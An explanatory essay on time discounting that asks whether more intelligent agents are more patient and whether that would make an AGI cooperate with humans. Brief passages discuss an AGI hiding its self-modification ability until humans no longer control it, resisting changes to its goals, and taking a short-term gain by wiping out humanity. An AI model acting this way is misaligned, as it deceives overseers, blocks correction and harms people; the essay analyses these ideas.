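# Intelligence and time discounting: whether more capable agents are more patient, and what follows for AI

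## Time discounting and the claim that smarter agents are more patient

Time discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Someone who would rather have 100 dollars today than 110 next year discounts the future, and so does an animal that takes a small meal now over a larger one later. The less an agent discounts, the more patient it is. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* (Keidel, Rramani and colleagues, 2021), a review of the psychological research, describes discounting as ubiquitous in people and widespread among other species, but remarkably variable between individuals.

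That variation raises the question of whether more capable agents discount less. The answer matters for artificial intelligence because some people expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to be patient, and therefore to cooperate with humans instead of exploiting them. A 2010 comment on an internet forum made this argument in a few sentences.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

The discount factor, written δ, is the weight an agent puts on a benefit one period away relative to the same benefit now. It lies between 0 and 1, and a patient agent has a δ close to 1. Under exponential discounting (computer scientists say "geometric"), the weight falls by the same proportion with each period of delay, so a benefit t periods away gets the weight δ^t. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight is 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more discounting. The table gives the value today of 100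 received after three different delays, for an exponential agent with δ = 0.9 per year and a hyperbolic agent with k = 0.25.

| 100 received in | Exponential, δ = 0.9 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| 10 years | 34.9 | 28.6 |
| 50 years | 0.5 | 7.4 |

The hyperbolic agent values the money less than the exponential agent does at delays of one and ten years. The curves cross between 14 and 15 years, and at fifty years the hyperbolic value is about fourteen times the exponential one. This happens because the hyperbolic discount rate falls as the delay grows. *Function-coherent gambles* (2025), a paper on the mathematics of choice over time, gives the rate as k/(1 + kt), which here is 25 per cent a year at the start, about 7 per cent after ten years and under 2 per cent after fifty. The exponential agent's rate, on the same continuous measure, stays at about 10.5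 per cent. Which of these two agents is more patient therefore depends on the delay, and the same can be true of any comparison between a clever agent and a less clever one.

Exponential discounting also gives almost no weight to the distant future, even at rates that sound modest. The LessWrong essay *Against Discount Rates* calculates that at 5 per cent a year, sparing one person from torture today would justify torturing 168 people a century later.

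The two curves also differ in whether an agent keeps to its plans. Suppose both agents can have 100 on a certain date or 120 a year after that date. Ten years before the first date, the hyperbolic agent values the two payments at 28.6 and 32.0, and plans to wait for the larger. One year before, it values them at 80 each. On the day itself, it values them at 100 and 96, so the passage of time alone has reversed its preference, and it takes the 100. The exponential agent multiplies the 120 by 0.9 for the extra year, whatever the date. This gives 108, which is more than 100, so it always waits.

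Economists call an agent time-consistent if its plans never reverse in this way merely because time passes. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) credits the economist Robert Strotz with showing in 1955 that exponential discounting at a constant rate is the only discount function with this property. The reversals can repeat indefinitely. In the simulations of *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), a hyperbolic agent with a parameter of 1.8 kept planning to take the small immediate reward now and start towards the larger, delayed one at the next step, but it put off the start again each time. The geometric agents stuck to their plans at every setting. The hyperbolic agent also stuck to its plans at every other parameter value tested, which mildly surprised the experimenters. Hyperbolic discounting therefore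 makes reversals possible but not inevitable.

Many studies of people use a third, hybrid formula called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives every delayed benefit the weight βδ^t. The factor β, which is below 1, is a flat penalty for any delay, and researchers call it present bias. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, 100 in a year is worth 72 today. Such an agent chooses between any two future dates exactly as an exponential discounter would, and its preferences can reverse only when one of the options becomes available immediately.

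Researchers can't observe a discount rate directly, so they infer it from choices such as "$20 now or $30 in 1 month?", an example Keidel and colleagues use. A person who finds the two options equally good has a monthly δ of two thirds, provided that $30 is worth 1.5 times as much to them as $20, which experimenters often assume.

### The effective horizon

The effective horizon summarizes an exponential agent's discount curve in a single number. It is the present value of receiving one unit in every period forever, starting now, which is 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). The effective horizon is 10 periods at δ = 0.9, 100 at δ = 0.99 and 1,000 at δ = 0.999, so small differences in δ near 1 mean large differences in patience.

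The agent still gives some weight to rewards beyond the effective horizon. At δ = 0.9, the first ten periods carry only about 65 per cent of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of periods needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the weight. If that fraction is 5 per cent, the horizon is 29 periods at δ = 0.9 and 299 at δ = 0.99. Hyperbolic discounting has no equivalent of 1/(1 − δ) because, as *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) points out, its weights do not add up to a finite sum.

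*General Discounting versus Average Reward* states that for any agent with a fixed discount factor, no matter how patient it is, there is a task that needs a longer effective horizon than the agent has.

### Four meanings of "long-term"

This mathematics concerns how much an agent cares about later outcomes. In ordinary speech, "she thinks long-term" can mean that, but it can also mean that she foresees a lot, has self-control, or finishes big projects. People easily confuse these meanings when they argue about intelligence and patience.

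In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, the standard review in economics, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) stress throughout that a preference for earlier benefits differs from the other influences on choices over time. A lender who refuses a ten-year loan because the borrower may go bankrupt is responding to risk. Pure time preference means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later.

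Predicting later outcomes is a matter of the planning horizon, which is how far ahead an agent considers the consequences of its actions. A chess program that searches four moves deep may take a pawn and lose its queen on the sixth move because its search never reached that position. This behaviour is as-if discounting, since it looks like impatience but comes from poor foresight. *Time Consistent Discounting* describes a "constant horizon" agent that gives full weight to rewards within a fixed number of steps and no weight to anything later. An observer would struggle to distinguish this agent, which does not care about rewards beyond its horizon, from one that cares about them but cannot foresee them.

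Resisting temptation is another separate problem. The hyperbolic agent in the example above knew about the 120 and preferred it ten years ahead, but gave in when the smaller payment was near. Psychologists call the human capacity to hold back at such moments inhibitory control. Keidel and colleagues report that people with better inhibitory control tend to discount less, as do people who think more about the future, but both links are small. A test of inhibitory control is therefore a poor substitute for measuring discounting, at least in humans.

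The ability to carry out long tasks is different from patience. For AI systems, it is usually measured by the task horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the system can complete it at a stated success rate. A system could finish a week's worth of programming while giving no weight to anything that happens after the job is done, and a person who cares deeply about the next century can be unable to keep a diary for a month.

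### The 2010 claim

The forum comment grew out of a dispute about whether advanced AI would be dangerous by default. On 29 October 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published an essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. Goertzel had once held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute for AI, an organisation concerned with the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He used "Scary Idea" to mean the belief that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He could find no clear statement of the argument for this belief, so he put one together. Its first step was that a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.

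Goertzel called that step reasonably plausible but did not accept it, arguing that nobody yet understood how breadth of intelligence relates to depth of empathy. He suggested that enough real-world intelligence might tend to bring a sense of connectedness that works against crushing other minds, but he was not sure either way.

Members of LessWrong, a forum with close ties to the institute, discussed the essay in a thread titled *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010). One member had called it an "obvious truth" that the possible minds include every combination of intelligence and empathy. Another disagreed, arguing that beyond a certain point intelligence requires empathy because the consequences of lacking it are too severe. The commenter said the AGI itself would suffer these consequences, because it would give up positive-sum games (dealings from which every party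 gains) "of potentially infinite length and utility" for a finite, short-term gain. The commenter called this "time-discounting" and said that time-discounting and increasing intelligence show a "very high correlation" in nature, so close that many people speak of cause and effect.

The commenter was probably Mark Waser, though the evidence is circumstantial. *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, a LessWrong post under his name, similarly argues that evolution and history show cooperation and ethics to be "stable attractors" and that a rational agent behaves ethically to get help and avoid interference.

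In further comments, the commenter explained that the severe consequences were all missed opportunities. They did not include punishment by humans, since the commenter accepted that humanity could do little to hurt a sufficiently powerful AGI. An AGI that missed these opportunities would be doing worse than it could, and so would be less intelligent than it could be, by a standard the commenter borrowed from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, whose theoretical agent AIXI behaves optimally in any computable environment. The commenter also argued that the length of the relationship mattered, and that human psychopaths can prosper without empathy partly because they do not live long enough for the losses to mount up. But the commenter allowed that if the AGI needed the short-term gain urgently enough, and preserving humanity was not among its goals, the intelligent course would be to take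 the gain and wipe humanity out.

The effective horizon shows how much this depends on δ. Suppose cooperation with humans gives the AGI one unit of utility in every period forever, while a betrayal that ends the cooperation gives it 50 units at once. At δ = 0.9, endless cooperation is worth 10 units, so the AGI betrays them. At δ = 0.99, it is worth 100 units, so the AGI cooperates. In this example, endless cooperation has infinite utility only for an agent that does not discount at all.

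The comment's wording is a problem, however, because more time discounting normally means less patience. Taken literally, a high correlation between intelligence and time-discounting would mean that the most intelligent creatures are the most short-sighted, and that a superintelligent machine would be the most likely to take a quick gain. The commenter almost certainly didn't mean this. "Time-discounting" may have meant the skill of weighing later benefits properly against earlier ones, or it may have been a slip. Either way, the argument works only if intelligence correlates with patience.

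With the sign put right, the argument has three premises:

1. Intelligence brings patience. The commenter's evidence came from nature, so the link has to hold among living things and then carry over to machines. It also has to concern caring about later outcomes, since an AGI could foresee centuries of cooperation and still put no weight on them.
2. Patience makes cooperation pay. A patient agent must do better by keeping a long relationship going than by cashing it in. This would give the AGI a selfish reason to cooperate, which is less than the empathy that the commenter set out to defend.
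3. Humans are partners worth keeping. The commenter professed no empathy at all for the bacterium *E. coli*, on the ground that nobody can play positive-sum games with it. Humans must therefore stand on the other side of that line even from the viewpoint of a vastly more capable machine, and it was here that other members of the forum objected most, replying that such a machine could find better uses for the matter humans are made of.

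## Decision theory: whether rationality requires caring about the future

The premise that intelligence brings patience would be most secure if good reasoning were enough to make an agent patient, because the link would then hold for any capable agent, however evolution or programmers had shaped it. If reasoning does not change the discount rate, intelligence and patience may still occur together, but only because something else, such as natural selection or training, produces both.

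### The discount rate as part of a goal

David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. On this view, a discount rate is one of an agent's desires. The agent can reason about how to get $100 next year and how likely the plan is to work, but no fact settles how much it should want $100 next year compared with $100 today.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar claim about machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both in theory and as physical machines. The simulations of hyperbolic and geometric agents described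 earlier are a small example, since the experimenters changed the discount function but not the planner.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Extreme impatience resembles the second case. An agent that gives no weight to next year has no reason to spend this year learning, so if it has to build its own intelligence, it may never become very capable. Patience and intelligence would then be correlated because patience leads to intelligence, the reverse of what the forum commenter needed.

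An impatient agent also has no obvious reason to make itself patient. Suppose an agent with a δ of 0.5 per year can have 10 now or 15 in a year. It values the 15 at 7.5, so it takes the 10. If it first raised its δ to 0.99, it would wait for the 15, which is a loss of 2.5 by its current weights. A more intelligent agent with the same δ would be better at recognising this loss. Agents generally have a reason to protect their present goals, because they are more likely to achieve those goals if they still have them later. Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity. There are exceptions here too, mostly when other agents are watching. An agent might adopt the goal of honouring its commitments, and let others verify this, because they would not deal with it otherwise. The impatient agent in the example would agree to become patient in exchange for any immediate payment above 2.5.

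Better reasoning can also make an impatient agent act patiently while its discount rate stays the same. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) point out in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money at that rate. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the agent with a δ of 0.5 might have to choose between 100 now and 110 in a year. If it understands lending, it takes the 110, borrows 104.76 against it, and spends the loan at once. An observer who saw only that it chose the 110 would think it patient. This requires a willing lender and a benefit the agent can sell or borrow against, so it works better for money than for most other things.

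The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are common. Bostrom adds that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might be hard in practice. Intelligence and patience could therefore correlate strongly among animals, people or trained AI systems without contradicting the thesis.

### The case against pure time preference

Many philosophers have held that pure time preference is a mistake. John Rawls, following Henry Sidgwick, wrote in 1971 that the "mere difference of location in time" gives no rational ground for caring more or less about something. He let people favour a nearer benefit because it is more certain, or because they will enjoy it less when they are older, but not merely because it is nearer. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a philosophy paper on whether anyone ought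 to discount exponentially, traces this position, called temporal neutrality, back through Adam Smith and Spinoza to ancient times.

In his best-known example, Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, even though pain hurts him as much on Tuesdays as on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. An opponent of discounting can say the same of someone who accepts great pain in ten years to avoid a little tomorrow, because both preferences depend only on the date of the pain, which seems arbitrary.

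The most quoted attack on discounting comes from *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), in which the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He declined to discount later enjoyments, calling the practice "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on "weakness of the imagination". He was making two separate claims, that discounting is wrong and that people discount because they picture later pleasures too dimly.

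Defenders of discounting reply, following Hume, that no preference is irrational on its own, and that reason can only find fault with a set of preferences that conflict. They also argue that zero discounting requires too much sacrifice. Under Ramsey's rule, the amount saved, multiplied by the marginal utility of money (the extra enjoyment from one more pound), should equal the gap between present enjoyment and the highest attainable level, which he called bliss. In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300. Living on the remaining £200 gives it 3 units of utility, which is 5 short of the 8 units at bliss. An extra pound at that level is worth about a sixtieth of a unit, so saving £300 satisfies the rule (300/60 = 5). Ramsey conceded that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. He had left out wars and earthquakes that might destroy the savings, but he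 also thought that a growing population was a reason to save even more.

Not discounting also creates a mathematical problem. An endless future with 1 unit of enjoyment a year and one with 2 units both add up to infinity, so the totals can't rank them. Ramsey avoided this by adding up the shortfall from bliss, which can be finite, but his method assumed a population of constant size. The economist Tjalling Koopmans later argued that there seems to be no way to give everyone equal weight in an endlessly growing population. The dispute continues. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) sets Ramsey and the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who wanted equal treatment for everybody's welfare, against Koopmans and Kenneth Arrow.

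Much of that argument concerns fairness between generations and does not necessarily apply to how one agent views its own future. Ramsey seems to have distinguished the two. Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, quotes a 1925 talk to a private Cambridge society in which Ramsey said that the world would one day cool and die, but that the present value of this "at compound interest is almost nothing". Dasgupta accepts the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in his paper.

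Defenders of discounting can add that a person changes over time. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals" and compared them to a family of brothers. If the person who will draw my pension is partly someone else, my caring less about him looks more like selfishness than error, and a highly intelligent agent can be selfish. Strotz also suggested that people who find discounting irrational were trained so strongly as children that their tastes changed. Even if so, that wouldn't show that they are wrong about discounting.

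Parfit also raised a problem for temporal neutrality. Many people would rather have had a large pain in the past than have a small one in the future, even though this makes their lives worse overall. Full neutrality rules out this preference, but few people want to correct it.

I don't think either side has a decisive argument, and "rational" means more here than "intelligent" does in the debate about AI. Bostrom takes no position on whether Parfit's Tuesday man is irrational, because the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning. A machine might likewise be highly skilled and still discount the future heavily, perhaps because of a philosophical fault that never impairs its performance. Only one of Ramsey's two charges, that discounting comes from weak imagination, suggests that more intelligence would reduce it. A more capable mind might picture later pleasures more clearly,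 but that would remove only as-if discounting, not pure time preference.

### Why consistency requires a constant rate

Reason might still constrain discounting by ruling out plans that conflict. This became the standard argument for the exponential formula, although its inventors did not present the formula as a rule for rational people. Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary and wrote that the idea that it could influence ethical judgements "deserves the impatience of modern economists".

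Ramsey had also used a constant rate in the second part of his paper, for a reason close to the later argument. If people in 1928 discounted the first fifty years at a high rate and later years at a low one, they would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the low rate, while people alive in 2000 would compare them at the high rate. Only a constant rate fitted his assumption that every generation had the same system of preferences. He needed this condition to keep his model coherent, but he still thought the right rate was zero.

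Strotz generalized the point to one person who keeps reconsidering a plan. In a version with separate periods, the proof takes four steps.

1. Let D(t) be the weight on a benefit t periods away, with D(0) = 1, and assume that the weight depends only on the delay.
2. An agent planning today trades off period t against the period after it by the ratio D(t + 1)/D(t).
3. When period t arrives, the same two periods are zero and one period away, so the ratio is now D(1)/D(0), which is just D(1).
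4. The agent keeps to every such plan only if the two ratios are equal for every t. Each weight must then be D(1) times the one before, so D(t) = δ^t with δ = D(1).

The hyperbolic agent from the earlier example, with k = 0.25, fails at the last step. When it plans ahead, it values a reward in year eleven at 0.93 times the same reward in year ten, but when year ten arrives, it values the later reward at only 0.8 times the earlier one.

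The assumption in the first step matters. Strotz gives the example of wanting champagne on his birthday, 26 September. He may value it more on that date than on any other, but the date is fixed, so the preference causes no reversal. *Time Consistent Discounting* proves more generally that an agent can attach any weights to calendar dates and still stick to its plans, as long as the relative weights of future dates never change. For example, an agent that cares fully about everything up to the end of 2030, and not at all about anything later, is consistent.

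Consistency also doesn't determine how steep the curve should be. An agent with a δ of 0.5 per day values 100 in two weeks at less than 0.01 today, yet it will never reverse a plan just because time has passed. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* derives exponential discounting from two requirements: an agent's ranking of dated outcomes should not change as the present moves forward, and the calendar date should not matter in itself. Any discount rate, including zero, satisfies both. Requiring a rate of zero takes a stricter condition, under which someone who prefers a red car to a blue one must still prefer the red car if it would arrive in a hundred years and the blue one today. The paper suggests that defending this condition would mean giving up Hume's view of preferences.

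### How an inconsistent agent loses

Inconsistency can cost an agent money. In an example from Miller and Yampolskiy, an agent weights a payment t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday it considers a choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. It values these at 8 and 10, so it wants to wait. On Tuesday it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

A trader could exploit this. Suppose the agent begins with a claim to the 16. On Monday the trader offers to exchange it for the 30 on Wednesday, for a fee of 1. The exchange is worth 2 to the agent, so it pays. On Tuesday the trader offers to reverse the exchange for a fee of 0.5. The agent would give up something it values at 15 and receive 15.5 after the fee, so it pays again. It now has the 16 it started with but is 1.5 poorer, and the trader has taken no risk.

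The agent loses because it does not foresee its own change of mind. Economists call such an agent naive, and they call an agent that knows its future preferences sophisticated. A sophisticated agent would refuse Monday's offer because it would know that it was going to hand the 30 back. But it would pay up to 2 for a contract that made the exchange permanent. Strotz calls this precommitment and gives an example from his own life: he took his university salary over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. If precommitment is impossible, the agent can choose the best plan among those it will follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning.

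A naive agent can end up with no reward at all. *Time Consistent Discounting* describes one that looks only two steps ahead and can stop at any time to collect a reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At every step it plans to stop at the next one, where the reward is a little larger, so it never collects anything. A sophisticated version would stop at the first or second step. But the paper also proves that small inconsistencies cause only small losses, so rounding errors in an agent's discount function would do little harm.

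This probably doesn't make inconsistency irrational. Miller and Yampolskiy observe that economists call an agent rational if its preferences are complete and orderly and it acts on them, and an agent whose preferences change over time can meet that standard at every moment. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) go further, arguing that a properly forward-looking agent cares about its overall well-being in all future periods, including the pleasure it will get from anticipating later ones, and that any such agent must be inconsistent.

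For example, suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.4 to its well-being tomorrow, 0.2 to its well-being the day after, and half the previous day's weight to each further day. An enjoyment two days away counts directly, at 0.2. It also adds to tomorrow's well-being through anticipation, which counts at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, for a total of 0.36. The weights on enjoyments from today onwards are 1, 0.4, 0.36, 0.324 and so on. After a steep first drop, each is 0.9 times the last, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with a β of about 0.44. The present bias here comes from caring about future well-being, including anticipation, and not only about future enjoyments, and a more intelligent agent need not regard it as a flaw.

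### Whether a capable agent would rewrite itself

A sophisticated agent that could edit its own preferences could precommit directly. Miller and Yampolskiy show that their agent could do this by replacing the weight 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the edit. If it makes the change on Monday, then on Tuesday m is 1, and it values the two payments at 8 and 10, as it did on Monday, so it waits for the 30. Goal-content integrity supports this edit, because Monday's agent is protecting its goals from Tuesday's agent.

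Freezing its weights in this way also makes a hyperbolic discounter steadily more patient, which helps the forum commenter's case. On the day of the change, the agent gives a benefit tomorrow half the weight of one today. Ten days later the figure is 0.92, and after a hundred days it is 0.99. The agent is still as tempted as before by anything it can get on the first day. An exponential agent with a δ of 0.5 has no inconsistency to repair, so its discount factor stays at 0.5. The effect of self-modification on patience therefore depends on the discount curve the agent starts with.

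The other remedy can instead make an agent less patient. In Strotz's solution, someone who cannot precommit and plans consistently acts on a constant discount rate, equal to their rate for the immediate future. For the agent with k = 0.25, that is 25 per cent a year at every delay, and the present value of 100 received in ten years falls from 28.6 to 8.2. Later work, beginning with the economist Robert Pollak's in 1968, gives less extreme answers, but planning consistently can still reduce patience.

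An AGI might also leave its preferences as they are, and Miller and Yampolskiy give six possible reasons:

- Its creators may have blocked such edits.
- It may dislike changing itself, or the change may get in the way of its other goals.
- It may find another way to control its future self, for example by leaving that self with less information or intelligence.
- It may hide the ability until humans no longer control it.
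- It may be too busy. In an expanding universe, even a few nanoseconds' delay puts some resources out of reach for ever.
- It may lack a reliable clock, because time passes more slowly at high speed or near a black hole. A copy that came back from another star would have a smaller m than the original, and the two would disagree.

The fourth and fifth reasons only postpone the edit, and the sixth matters only to an agent that plans to travel in unusual ways. The first three could prevent it indefinitely. The inference from capability to consistency therefore doesn't always hold, but it is reasonable for an agent that knows its own preferences, can edit them safely and has no easier way to bind itself.

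Miller and Yampolskiy also think that if an AGI's preferences emerged unpredictably from its code, they would almost certainly be inconsistent over time, because most discount functions are. This assumes that nothing in the process favours exponential discounting, which is consistent. They advise programmers who can choose an AGI's preferences to make them consistent, since an AGI that disagrees with its future self is harder to align with anyone else.

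### Paying to become patient

People sometimes seem to work at becoming more patient. *On the Endogenous Determination of Time Preference* (1994), by the economists Gary Becker and Casey Mulligan, models the weight a person puts on the future as depending partly on the time and effort they spend imagining it. Suppose someone gives next year's enjoyment a weight of 0.5, and could raise this to 0.6 by an effort that reduces their enjoyment now by 5 units. If they expect 100 units next year, the effort adds 10 to their total and is worth making. If they expect 30, it adds only 3, which is less than they give up. People with more to look forward to therefore put more effort into becoming patient, and since patient people save more, differences in wealth can grow. Becker and Mulligan claim that most of the evidence on saving and consumption fits their approach.

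The model is consistent with the earlier argument that an impatient agent has no reason to change. It shows a net gain only because it counts the higher weight as a gain in itself. At the original weight of 0.5, next year's 100 units are worth 50 both before and after the effort, so the person has only lost 5. Becker and Mulligan's way of counting makes some sense for people. Someone who pictures a pleasant retirement may enjoy it in advance, or may be correcting the weak imagination that Ramsey complained of. An AI that already foresees later outcomes clearly, and has a low δ as part of its goal, would gain nothing by giving up the 5 units.

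## Limited foresight that looks like impatience

Eight years before Ramsey blamed weak imagination, the economist Arthur Pigou wrote that "our telescopic faculty is defective" and that people therefore see future pleasures on a smaller scale. If this is right, an agent could care fully about the future and still act impatiently, and a more capable agent could act more patiently with the same values.

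### The shallow chess program

Two participants in a 2010 forum debate disagreed about whether such behaviour counts as discounting. One of them gave the example of a chess program with a shallow search. The program uses a quick formula to judge the positions where its search stops, so it falls for its opponent's sacrifices and misses sacrifices of its own that would help it later. A more powerful program searches further and makes fewer of these mistakes. The participant concluded that limited resources lead to temporal discounting in all kinds of agents, and that agents with greater abilities become more future-oriented.

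The other participant replied that chess involves no discounting, because a win is worth the same after 5 moves or 50. On this view, how much an agent cares about the future is settled before it considers how to act, so a shortage of computing power can't determine it. A shortage also doesn't force an agent to ignore distant events, since it could estimate them with a less accurate method that needs less computation.

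The critic also described a problem that more foresight would not solve. Someone plays go in a coffee shop for ever, gaining 1 unit for each win and losing 1 for each loss. A week of lessons requires giving up 50 units and a week of play, but permanently turns 1 per cent of the player's losses into wins. Without discounting, a permanent gain outweighs any one-off sacrifice, so the player should keep taking lessons and never go back to the coffee shop. The usual solution is to include a discount rate in the player's values.

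The first participant accepted that agents can have such values, but still wanted to call the chess program's behaviour discounting, because benefits it fails to foresee get no weight in its decisions. The critic also rejected this, arguing that failing to predict the future does not make an agent indifferent to it, even though indifference may be why an agent doesn't bother to predict.

The critic seems right about values, and the difference determines whether more computing power would change an agent's choice. With enough computing power, the shallow program would see that taking a pawn leads to the loss of its queen, and it would leave the pawn alone. The "constant horizon" agent described earlier would still take the pawn, because the loss of the queen falls beyond the point where it stops caring.

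### How noisy forecasts produce a discount curve

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) describes an agent that estimates each future benefit by imagining it, and does so less reliably as the delay grows. The agent doesn't discount the future or ignore benefits beyond some point, but it behaves as if it discounted them. Gabaix and Laibson show that this apparent discounting can follow the hyperbolic formula exactly.

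Suppose the value of a certain kind of benefit, such as a holiday, has mean μ and variance σ_u². The agent knows this and uses it as its starting belief, or prior. To judge a particular holiday t periods away, the agent runs a mental simulation. The result is s = u + ε, where u is the holiday's true value and ε is a random error with mean zero and variance σ_ε²t, which grows in proportion to the delay.

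The agent should not take this result at face value. If the simulation gives an unusually high value, part of that is probably error, and the noisier the simulation, the larger that part is likely to be. When both the values and the errors follow a normal distribution, Bayes' rule weights each source of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The prior has a precision of 1/σ_u² and the simulation has a precision of 1/(σ_ε²t). The simulation's share of the total is therefore:

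D(t) = σ_u²/(σ_u² + σ_ε²t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = σ_ε²/σ_u²

The agent's best estimate is μ + D(t)(s − μ). Over many simulations the errors cancel, so the average estimate is μ + D(t)(u − μ). If the prior average μ is zero, this equals D(t)u, the true value multiplied by a hyperbolic discount weight.

An agent with α = 0.1 gives a benefit 10 periods away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.5. A more capable agent might average four independent simulations, which cuts the noise variance to a quarter and α to 0.025. It gives the same benefit a weight of 1/(1 + 0.025 × 10) = 0.8. Suppose both agents can have 10 now or 15 in ten periods. On average, the first estimates the later benefit at 7.5 and takes the 10, while the second estimates it at 12 and waits. Both have the same values, and neither cares less about a benefit because it is later. This is the clearest way that ability could lower measured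 discounting.

The same arithmetic applies to losses. In one of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, a driver sees a distant pothole and can swerve to avoid it. Swerving means a loss of 2, hitting this pothole a loss of 4, and hitting an average pothole a loss of 1. The noise variance at that distance is nine times the prior variance, so the driver gives the simulation a weight of 0.1, estimates the loss from the pothole at 1.3 on average, and doesn't swerve. Averaging five independent simulations would raise the estimate to about 2.07, just enough to make swerving worthwhile.

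The discount curve is exactly hyperbolic only if noise variance grows in proportion to the delay, but the implied discount rate also falls with delay if the variance grows more and more slowly as the delay lengthens. Discounting would be exponential only if the variance grew exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider a heroic assumption.

They also give a version that is closer to the chess program. Suppose a future event consists of 10 independent details, and picturing one detail t periods ahead takes t mental steps. An agent with 20 steps can picture all ten details at a delay of two periods, five at four periods and two at ten periods, so the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. An agent with 40 steps can picture four details at ten periods, so its weight there is 0.4.

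### Ability, experience and commitment

Gabaix and Laibson predict that more intelligent agents will show less as-if discounting, and cite the negative correlation between IQ scores and measured discount rates in people, though that correlation has other possible explanations. Their more distinctive prediction is that the same agent will be patient in familiar situations and impatient in unfamiliar ones. They cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden (2015) in which monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10 per cent per second in an abstract computer task, but very little in a similar task designed to resemble foraging. A single fixed δ can't explain both results.

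Time to think should also help. In an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, people divided work between the present and a later date. Those who had an hour to consider the decision chose more patiently than those who decided at once.

The agent in the model can reverse its preferences as a reward approaches, just as a hyperbolic discounter can. But it reverses them because it sees the options more clearly, so it has no reason to restrict its later choices. Unlike the sophisticated agent discussed earlier, it would not pay for a binding contract. Gabaix and Laibson suggest this may explain why few people buy products whose only purpose is commitment, with exceptions such as website blockers. This is weak evidence for their model, because a naive hyperbolic discounter wouldn't buy them either. In fact, they prove that a researcher who wrongly assumed the agent was discounting, and fitted a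 discount function to its choices, would arrive at D(t).

Watching agents learn is a better test. Experience should make a short-sighted agent more patient without making it want commitment. Experience shouldn't change true time preferences, but someone whose preferences are inconsistent may learn to want commitment. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a 50-year-old who plays too much computer chess and finally realises that he has to delete the app.

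### Hyperbolic choices without any delay

Errors might also arise because it is hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth. If so, the hyperbolic pattern should also appear in problems that need similar arithmetic but involve no waiting. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested this in *Complexity and Time* by giving 500 people two sets of questions in random order. In one set, people compared a payment of between $40 and $52, delayed by up to seven years, with a list of smaller amounts available sooner. The other set replaced each month of delay with a 4 per cent reduction, so that "$50 in 12 months" became "$50 shrunk 12 times". The shrunk payment is available immediately and is worth 50 × 0.96¹² = $30.64, so any other valuation is a mistake. People could earn real money from the shrinking questions, but the delay questions were hypothetical.

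People undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. If each step is treated as a month, the annual discount rate implied by their answers fell by 4.8 percentage points for each additional year. It fell by 5.6 points in the real delay questions, so the pattern was 86 per cent as strong without any delay. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the shrinking questions gave a β of 0.85, which would normally count as strong evidence of present bias. People who gave low values to shrunk payments also tended to give low values to the matching delayed payments (correlation 0.34).

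In a second experiment, 645 people answered delay questions, said how certain they were of each valuation, and answered some questions twice. They expressed some doubt about 75 per cent of their decisions and changed their answers to 60 per cent of the repeated questions. In decisions with no doubt and no inconsistency, the discount rate fell a tenth as much at longer delays as it did in the rest. Enke and colleagues concluded that errors cause at least 90 per cent of this fall. They found a similar link between doubt and hyperbolic choices when another 500 people chose between real food-delivery vouchers.

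The researchers also made the problems harder by writing amounts or dates as arithmetic, with $40 appearing as (4 × 8/2) + (8 × 9/2) − 12, and allowing 25 seconds. The hyperbolic pattern became stronger.

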